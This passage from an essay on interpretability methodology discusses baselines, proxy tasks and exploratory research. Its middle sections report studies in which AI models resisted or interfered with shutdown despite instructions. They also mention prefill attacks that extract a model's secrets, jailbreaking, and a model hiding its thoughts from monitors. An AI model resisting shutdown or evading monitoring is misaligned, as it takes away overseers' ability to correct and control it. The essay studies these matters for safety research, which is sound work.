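3. Fill the prompt with as many labelled examples as are useful.
4. Sample several answers and let a classifier or another model pick the best (best-of-N sampling).
5. Fine-tune the model on examples.
6. Use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards for its answers, as a last resort.

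Each step also tests a later one. Best-of-N sampling shows what highly rewarded answers look like, so a researcher can find a fault in the reward before spending days on reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, Perez recommends checking that the loss beats random guessing, which for two equally likely answers means a loss below −log(0.5), or about 0.69. He wrote the tips for experimental alignment research outside interpretability, but offers the order of these steps as an example of how to set priorities elsewhere.

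The steps also produce a series of scores that could serve as baselines in a paper if somebody records them and later tunes the best ones. Perez's tips emphasize speed more. His rough weights for judging a collaborator give 70% to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45% for implementation speed, and none of the criteria mentions baselines. A student could meet all of them and still write a paper with a weak comparison.

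Nanda's advice covers both norms more explicitly. He also supervises projects in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and DeepMind's post uses several of these projects as examples. In one, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They began simply, by measuring how much the trained model's predictions for each token differed from the original model's. The predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the trained model went back to reconsider. This suggested that the original model could already reconsider but was bad at doing so at the right time. A hybrid that used the trained model only to decide when the original model should go back recovered much of the improvement from training.

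Google DeepMind says the students had little need to compare their simple measure with other ways of finding differences between models, because their contribution was an insight about reasoning. They did need baselines for the hybrid's performance, since readers couldn't otherwise judge how much it had recovered. The team considers baselines crucial for papers that contribute a method, but mainly wants falsifiable predictions from papers that explain a phenomenon. A student can therefore learn both to start simple on every project and to choose comparisons that fit the claim.

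In another MATS project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in all of its training data. The obvious solution is better data, but their task excluded it because developers sometimes can't remove such a cue. They tried several ideas and datasets before they settled on removing the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. Excluding the simplest method is fair when the restriction is realistic, as it was here, but a mentor should question a restriction whose main effect is to make the new method necessary.

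Courses now pass this advice on. MAIA, a student group at MIT, has a week of reading on research practice that includes the Steinhardt essays, Nanda's 2025 guide to writing machine learning papers, and guides by Perez, John Schulman and Paul Christiano. The week's stated objectives emphasise information gain and fast experiments.

Speed is also easier to teach than judgement about which ideas to rule out. A commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* argues that researchers rarely learn a general lesson from one failed idea in deep learning, so they should try many approaches quickly. Perez agrees, and adds that language model researchers who get stuck can usually find an easier problem nearby. Switching to an easier problem may be good career advice, but it does little to help when somebody has to solve the original one.

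### What counts as simple

Whether a method is simple depends on the tools a team already has. Google DeepMind accepts this and gives the example of a team that has trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that describe how one layer affects later ones. That team can easily turn its transcoders into diagrams of a model's computation, so these diagrams are a standard tool for it and belong near the start of the list of methods to try. A team that first had to train the transcoders would be taking on a large project.

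Access to the model matters as much as tools. Researchers can read a model's reasoning only if its developer reveals it, and steering requires the model's weights, so few people outside Anthropic could have repeated the work on Sonnet 4.5. When Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with DeepMind's clearer prompt, the DeepMind team said it couldn't really investigate, because the models were closed.

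AI coding agents may also change the order. A reader of Perez's tips asks whether fast implementation still matters when anyone can have an agent run a batch of experiments. If an agent cut the time for the new method in the worked example from 60 days to 4, the method's chance per day would rise to 0.15, just ahead of the probe's 0.13. The agent would presumably build the probe faster too, so the order might not change. But starting simple would save days rather than weeks, and the choice would depend more on which result the team could understand and check.

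A laboratory that has trained transcoders can sensibly use them before prompting. The publishing norm still applies, because the laboratory's readers may not have transcoders and need to know how well a prompt would have done.

### Stopping too early

A team that finds a simple method that works can also stop before it has answered the larger question. The shutdown case is a good test of this objection because other researchers continued the work. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* tried its own prompts, including one that told the model to prioritize allowing the shutdown over any other instruction. These prompts reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't end it. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts.

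*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) then reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules. Someone who had read only that a clearer prompt produced 100% compliance might not have expected either result.

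These findings don't refute DeepMind's explanation of Gemini's behaviour. The instructions differed, and the team had warned that its prompt might fail in a modified environment. The team concluded that behaviour this sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a survival drive, and the later results show even more sensitivity. But a developer who wants to know whether a model will let people shut it down needs an answer that covers many prompts and models, which one successful prompt can't provide.

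A commenter on the DeepMind post raises a deeper objection, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish a task is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, since staying on helps with almost any task. An explicit instruction may override that reasoning in one case and leave it intact in others. The team replied that this differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation, which training might have produced and which the experiment neither found nor ruled out. The two sides disagree partly about which question the investigation was meant to answer, and finding a prompt that fixes the behaviour doesn't resolve that disagreement.

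Before stopping, a team can run the experiment most likely to disprove its simple explanation. DeepMind partly did this when it told Gemini that a newer model would replace it and when it tried the prompt on o3 and o4-mini. Schlatter and colleagues went further by varying the wording, the position of the instruction and the model. A team can do all of this without access to a model's internals.

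## Whether baseline requirements hold back exploratory research

One successful prompt can end an investigation before anyone has learned much about the model, and some researchers fear that demands for measurable results could do the same to interpretability as a whole. They are mainly worried about exploratory research, which follows curiosity about a phenomenon without a task fixed in advance. Their case against strict baseline requirements has three premises and a conclusion:

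- New ideas start out worse than mature ones.
- Nobody can foresee what a new idea will eventually be good for.
- A baseline test measures only how well an idea performs now.
- Strict requirements therefore end ideas that would have paid off later.

A baseline requirement endangers an idea only when a reviewer, funder or manager also requires the new method to beat the baseline. If authors only have to run a baseline and report its score, a team whose method loses can publish the loss and keep working. Most of the rules that conferences and funders have written require only the comparison, although Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that outperform black-box baselines.

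### Neural networks before 2012

Defenders of unfashionable research often cite neural networks. Potts (2025) recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people once mocked them as a dead end. In 2012, a network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. For much of the previous decade, other methods had done as well or better on many standard tasks. A funder that supported only the leading method for recognising photographs in 2005 would have dropped neural networks.

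A funder that looked at more than one task might have kept funding neural networks. In the 1990s they were already among the best methods for reading handwritten digits, and banks used them to read cheques. Their large improvement by 2012 came mostly from far more labelled images and faster processors, so a curve of accuracy against the amount of training data would have predicted their progress better than any single score. They also won over sceptics by beating strong competitors on a public test. This history supports patience with an idea that is losing, but gives little reason to exempt it from comparison.

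The example was also selected because it succeeded. Potts also lists theoretical physics, number theory and information theory as fields that people once considered irrelevant, and all of them paid off. A list of equally promising ideas that never did would be harder to compile, because people forget them. Capsule networks may belong on it. In 2017, Hinton and two colleagues introduced a version meant to capture how the parts of an object fit together. It did well on handwritten digits, but capsule networks haven't replaced ordinary networks on large collections of photographs. Hinton had been right about neural networks when many experts doubted him, so even an excellent record doesn't reliably predict an inventor's next success.

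Nobody can foresee the uses of an exploratory idea, whether it later succeeds or fails. This unpredictability is a reason to support a range of exploratory projects, but not to continue any particular one.

### What a strict test costs

The conclusion that strict requirements end some good ideas is almost certainly true. Whether that makes them a bad policy depends on what researchers do with the time they save. Suppose that one new idea in ten is useful, that a first test takes 0.1 researcher-years, and that developing an idea takes another full year. Suppose also that 30% of useful ideas beat a baseline in the first test, as do 5% of the others, by luck. (All these numbers are invented.)

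| Policy | Useful ideas kept | Other ideas kept | Researcher-years per idea | Useful ideas developed per 100 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop every idea | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| Develop only ideas that beat a baseline | 30% | 5% | 0.175 | 17.1 |
| Also develop ideas that make a successful, non-obvious prediction | 60% | 15% | 0.295 | 20.3 |

The strict policy discards 70% of the useful ideas but still produces nearly twice as many per researcher-year as developing every idea, because researchers can use the time saved to test new ones. If the field would only ever have 100 ideas, developing them all would yield ten useful ones and the strict policy would yield three. The critics' case is therefore much stronger when good ideas are scarcer than researchers' time.

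In this example, developing everything is also better than the strict policy if the ideas that lose at first are worth more than about 2.3 times as much as the early winners. Google DeepMind accepts that ideas that lose at first might be the most valuable, since basic science may produce rare but very large successes.

The policy in the last row does best here only because of the invented 60% and 15% figures. It gives an idea another way to avoid being rejected, which matters for research that aims to explain something.

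### Baselines that may stop working

A baseline test measures only present performance, for the baseline as well as for the new method. Google DeepMind found that prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, were the best available way to extract a model's secrets. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post expects these attacks to become less effective, because they depend partly on the model not detecting them. An interpretability tool that loses to a prefill attack in 2026 might therefore outperform it on a later model.

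The commenter suggests testing this now on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have some property, in this case knowledge of prefill attacks. The DeepMind team member who replied was open to using model organisms for a narrow question like this one, but preferred to find the behaviour in a real model and doubted that open-ended exploration of an artificial one would reveal much of use.

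Baselines may fail on a model that has learned to resist prefill attacks. A commenter on another post raises the extreme case, in which a model encrypts its thoughts and monitoring its output reveals nothing. An author who expects baselines to fail in such conditions can build a small version of them and run both methods. The experiment would be fair to both, because a model that resists prefill attacks may also be harder to interpret from its internals, so a team can't assume that its tool will work better than the baseline.

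### Galileo, Newton and Darwin

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replies to DeepMind's post with a story about glassmaking that he first told at the NeurIPS interpretability workshop. Around 1600, glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were grinding their finest glass into lenses for spectacles. Bau calls this "pragmatic glassmaking" and is grateful for it. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in June 1609, built his own and raised the magnification from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because the telescope let them see ships hours earlier. He then pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

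Bau thinks AI researchers are in a similar position, since they have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. He wants some of them to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no use. Of the three kinds of research in his laboratory, though, he ranks work that expands human insight above both such basic science and the detection of deception.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he had long been concerned with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope might help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the paragraph. The revised story fits fairly well with requiring strong baselines. Galileo's telescope had two obvious baselines, the naked eye and the Dutch telescope that magnified threefold, and it beat both. Showing that Jupiter has moons didn't require a comparison with another instrument, but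 it did require observations that other people could repeat. Galileo also had his results within about a year, so this isn't an example of an idea that performed badly for a long time.

In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo makes a more general objection. He is sceptical of choosing projects by their theory of change (an account of how the work will lead to some goal) or by whether they will prove useful within ten years. He thinks this reasoning steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

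Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with many of its ideas, replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. The two then found a deeper disagreement. Ngo thinks that work has to be principled to be reliably beneficial, whereas Shah thinks that many partial improvements can together reduce the risk from AI substantially. Ngo also explained that most of his criticism was directed at other areas of AI safety, which he considers less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

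Bau and Ngo object to choosing projects by their foreseeable usefulness, not to baselines. A researcher could follow their advice completely and still compare a new tool with a linear probe. In the same discussion, Ngo suggests that during the rise of deep learning, AI researchers stopped trying to understand cognition in order to improve measurable scores. If he is right, neural networks are an awkward example for defenders of curiosity-driven research, because they succeeded by winning on benchmarks while explaining less.

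### Whether metrics displace understanding

Yogesh objects to baselines in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). He describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how far they improve a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but others then judge them against black-box methods that don't require it. Yogesh expects the second scoreboard to displace the first, so that projects would survive by beating the baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. He advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

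Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, in which one language model describes another's activations in ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the explanation may describe something that isn't in the activation. Yogesh concludes that the method could fail on both scoreboards.

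This problem calls for a baseline rather than an exemption from one. Researchers could give the describing model only the text the original model had read, without its activations, and ask it to guess what the original model was thinking. If those guesses predicted the original model's behaviour just as well, the activations would have added nothing. The comparison would be equally useful for understanding the model and for monitoring it. Yogesh's complaint about cost is also weaker for tools than for discoveries, because anyone who uses a tool bears that cost too.

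The argument about incentives is more convincing. A score is easier to report than an insight, and a busy reviewer or manager may look only at the score. Researchers could reduce this risk by developing good measures of understanding, as *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) proposes. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, wants to understand neural networks completely. He compares this to fixing software with a debugger, which shows what the program is doing, instead of changing settings until the fault disappears. He expects fixes that nobody understands to fail without warning on future models.

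Gao suggests two ways to measure progress. One tests explanations of a model's features by replacing the model's activations with the ones they predict and checking whether it still performs as well. The other tests a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces a behaviour, by disrupting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists.

Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which Gao thinks leaves plenty of room for improvement. But such tests can't distinguish a promising method from a hopeless one, so researchers have to use weaker tests, which can overrate methods. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders scored almost as well for interpretability as trained ones. Measures of understanding therefore need random controls as much as practical tasks need baselines. Gao also observes that nobody wants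 to publish a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones only because the test was stricter. Strong baselines can also make results look less impressive, so authors have the same reason to avoid them.

One commenter doubts that complete understanding is possible, because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could comprehend. The commenter still wants most of this work to continue, since it may apply to future systems that are very different from current ones. Another thinks "promising" should describe research that could produce something useful after ten years of effort. Ten years may be the right horizon for some problems, but researchers still need a way to find out sooner if they are wrong.

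### Method claims and claims of understanding

As part of its answer, Google DeepMind distinguishes papers that contribute a method, which need baselines, from papers that explain a phenomenon, which need a falsifiable prediction. The prediction should be non-trivial and must come true. For example, the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal predicts that removing this direction will make the model answer harmful requests.

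The team prefers predictions that don't depend on interpretability concepts. Suppose researchers think they have found where a model represents the idea that it is being tested. They might show that a latent has a causal effect and that its top examples seem to be about testing, but the team would consider this weak evidence. It would be better evidence if steering with a vector made from prompts about testing changed how often the model attempts blackmail.

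"Non-trivial" is essential here, and a likelihood ratio makes it more precise:

ratio = P(result if the explanation is right) / P(result if the best rival explanation is right)

Suppose a reader gives an explanation a 20% chance of being right and treats the best rival as the only alternative. If a result has probability 0.9 under the explanation and 0.8 under the rival, seeing it raises the 20% to only about 22%. If its probability under the rival is just 0.1, the 20% rises to about 69%. The rival explanation thus serves much the same purpose as a baseline, and testing a prediction without considering rivals repeats the mistake of comparing a detector only with guessing.

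Lee and colleagues report a related criticism by Leavitt and Morcos, who argue that heatmaps and visualisations often build intuition without producing a falsifiable hypothesis. A prediction should also hold on new kinds of data. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers identified using chat-formatted text but that no longer worked as expected on ordinary web text.

Authors could abuse the distinction between methods and understanding by calling a new tool a contribution to understanding to avoid comparing it with anything. DeepMind's position limits this, because the team thinks that most safety-relevant contributions in interpretability are about methods. A detailed fact about a current model may not matter for future ones, but evidence that a technique can uncover such facts might. If a result matters for that reason, the technique needs to be compared with a baseline.

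*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to make predictions that require information about another model's internals, such as the effect of altering its activations. In one version, the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts that people can inspect, and a second part of the system answers questions from that list. Prediction accuracy gives a clear measure of progress, but the assistant may learn much that people don't. Predictions made from text alone would again be a useful baseline, and testing whether people predict the model better with the assistant's help would show how much they learn from it.

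### A fixed period of exploration

A curious researcher often has no claim to test at the start. Google DeepMind recommends exploring for a set period in a setting that resembles important aspects of future AI systems, and asking every few days what the main idea is. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that can confirm the insight, or moves on. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, but accepts that some subjects, such as the design of new architectures, need longer.

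The post states this rule more strictly in its main text than in its appendix. In the main text, the team says researchers who reach the end without a proxy task should set one more fixed period, but no more after that. In the appendix, the team describes the deadline as a check, after which researchers may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress.

The choice between the two rules could determine whether slow projects survive. Suppose a project that will eventually succeed has a constant chance of showing its first clear result, which takes six weeks on average. The chance of seeing that result is 1 − e^(−2/6), or 28%, within two weeks and 49% within four. Under the stricter rule, which allows two periods of two weeks, researchers would abandon about half of the projects that would eventually have succeeded. They would keep some of these under the gentler rule, but also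 more of the projects that would never succeed.

Jack Lindsey, whose five-person team at Anthropic does exploratory research, contrasts his approach with DeepMind's. He describes trying many tools on an interesting question until something makes sense, and finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that. One of his MATS projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" that a chatbot plays is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value along this direction makes it harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities.

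Google DeepMind concedes that this project might have gone nowhere if the team had looked for tasks from the start. It attributes the success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models and private training data, where there is a lot to discover. Most researchers don't have that access, so the team thinks those researchers need stricter limits. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one successful team how much access matters, and we don't hear about similar teams that explored for two months and found nothing.

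DeepMind also lets researchers choose the proxy task after they have the insight. This suits exploration, but researchers who try many tasks are more likely to find one that happens to support a false idea, so they should repeat a successful test on a new model or new data.

The team expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven science relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. It wants more pragmatic work at the margin and agrees that some people should continue to explore freely, although its members disagree about how many. Its evidence is an impression that most researchers don't take a pragmatic approach, and it says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Bau's view that the field neglects research that expands human insight is also an impression. Classifying a random sample of recent papers could partly settle this, though readers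 would still disagree about the right mix.

### Goodhart's law and proxy tasks

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. The law applies to proxy tasks because researchers can usually find ways to raise a score without advancing the larger goal. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

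A simple baseline can show that a benchmark is too easy, as when a search for the word "lie" scores as well as a lie detector. A rule that only checked whether a model denied having hazardous knowledge showed that part of Liars' Bench was too easy.

But a baseline can also benefit from a flaw in the test. Suppose one detector has learned something general about deception and scores 0.85, while a keyword search scores 0.95 because of how the test was written. Under a strict rule, the researchers would drop the better detector. This is probably the most direct way a baseline requirement could end a good idea, and it can happen to established ideas as well as new ones. The solution is to run both methods on data without the flaw, where the keyword search should fail.

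DeepMind advises researchers to look regularly for ways their task could diverge from the goal, and to change the task when it does. Researchers still have to judge when this has happened, and they have a motive to blame the task if their method has just lost and to avoid checking it if their method has just won. They could guard against this bias by writing down beforehand what would make them stop trusting the task. For the lie detector, they might agree to abandon the benchmark if the detector's score falls to near chance on lies without an explicit admission.

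### Three hard cases

Exploratory research can turn up a representation that has no use yet. For example, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying hallucinations with sparse autoencoders when they came across latents that seemed to be active only when a model knew facts about the person or thing in question. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, or say it didn't know the answer to simple questions.

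The claim that such a representation exists is a claim of understanding, so it has to explain the evidence better than rival explanations do, but it doesn't have to reduce hallucinations better than a prompt does. Models tend to know more about common names, so the latents might respond to how common a name is. Testing obscure names that the model knows well and common names that it knows little about would help separate the two explanations. DeepMind also warns that many steering vectors can interfere with a model's "I don't know" in uninteresting ways. It found this result more convincing because the search that produced the latents made no reference to refusing to answer.

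DeepMind says the work mattered more as evidence that autoencoders can reveal unexpected things than for what it showed about hallucinations. To support this claim about the method, researchers would have to give other people the same model and the same amount of time, but simpler tools, and see whether they also found the representation.

A new decomposition method, which splits a network into understandable parts, can lose to a baseline today but improve faster with scale. Suppose it scores 0.70, 0.76 and 0.82 on some task at three computing budgets, each ten times the last, while the baseline scores 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90. The gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13 to 0.08. If it kept shrinking by 0.05 per tenfold increase, the methods would be level after 1.6 more such increases, or at about 40 times the current budget.

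This is good evidence for continuing, even though the method has lost every comparison. A strict rule based on the latest score would end the project, but requiring both curves would probably save it. The extrapolation is optimistic, because scores usually rise more slowly as they approach their maximum. Authors who say a method will scale should therefore report results for at least three budgets and predict the result for the next one in advance. They also need to run the baseline, because their argument depends on how slowly it improves.

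Sparse autoencoders have had an unfavourable improvement curve in probing. Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement across eight designs from more than a year of research.

DeepMind doesn't recommend toy models, or small language models such as GPT-2 Small, for open exploration, because their quirks may not appear in advanced models. It requires a more convincing goal and proxy task from projects that use them. Gao, by contrast, thinks a method that could never work on the largest models might still be essential, because researchers who fully understood GPT-1 would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2.

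Gao's main example is his team's work on training models with sparse connections. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), or more than 1,500 channels at 64 per head. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, while his team trained new models to be easier to interpret.

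The evidence the team should have to provide depends on which of three claims it makes. It can show that a circuit explains the small model by disrupting the rest of the network, using the circuit to predict outputs on unusual inputs, and checking that random circuits of the same size do worse. To show that larger models work the same way, it has to find the mechanism in one. To show that sparse training is a good route to understandable models, it has to use an ordinary model of equal ability as a baseline and count the extra compute that sparse training takes. None of these tests requires the toy model to be useful, so a team should be able to publish the first claim alone.

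### Whether requirements have slowed the field

Nobody has measured whether baseline requirements slow exploratory research. Conferences seldom require particular baselines, and the funders' calls date only from 2025 and 2026, so there has been little time for an effect to appear. Open Philanthropy also didn't require comparisons with black-box methods for projects on how models represent concepts.

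Ambitious work has continued. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the returning executive director of the Alignment Research Center describes its search for mechanistic explanations as an "ambitious bet" and expects the organisation to grow rapidly. Its vice-president of research, Jacob Hilton, had worked on the study of rare outputs in which a black-box method did better, but that result evidently didn't end the programme. Google DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but it still announced a new version of Gemma Scope three weeks after its post on pragmatism.

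Some researchers have also changed direction because of results. DeepMind's interpretability team moved to other subjects, and EleutherAI dropped plans for a separate white-box lie detector when its black-box one worked well. Both decisions may have been right. They show that baselines influence what people work on, but not that the field lost anything valuable.

The years before these requirements offer a partial comparison. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still couldn't name a success story for interpretability in AI safety, though he was optimistic about the long term. His example was GPT-4o's extreme flattery of users. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem by studying the model's behaviour and changing its training and instructions, without help from interpretability. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon afterwards is a better candidate for a success.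 Years of fairly free exploration had produced little practical benefit for safety, but such research may simply take that long. Potts, a co-author of AxBench, wants the field to remain creative and chaotic while producing more concrete improvements to models.

The harm is hard to measure mainly because a requirement may discourage projects before anyone starts them. Researchers could estimate part of it by checking whether each interpretability method in common use today beat a strong baseline on any task when it first appeared. They would have to do the same for methods that were popular at the time and then disappeared. If nearly all the methods still in use had such a result early on, requiring one would do little harm. If many did not, the critics would have much better evidence than the example of Galileo. The study would still miss ideas that people abandoned before publishing, so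 it should include a survey asking researchers which projects they dropped and why.
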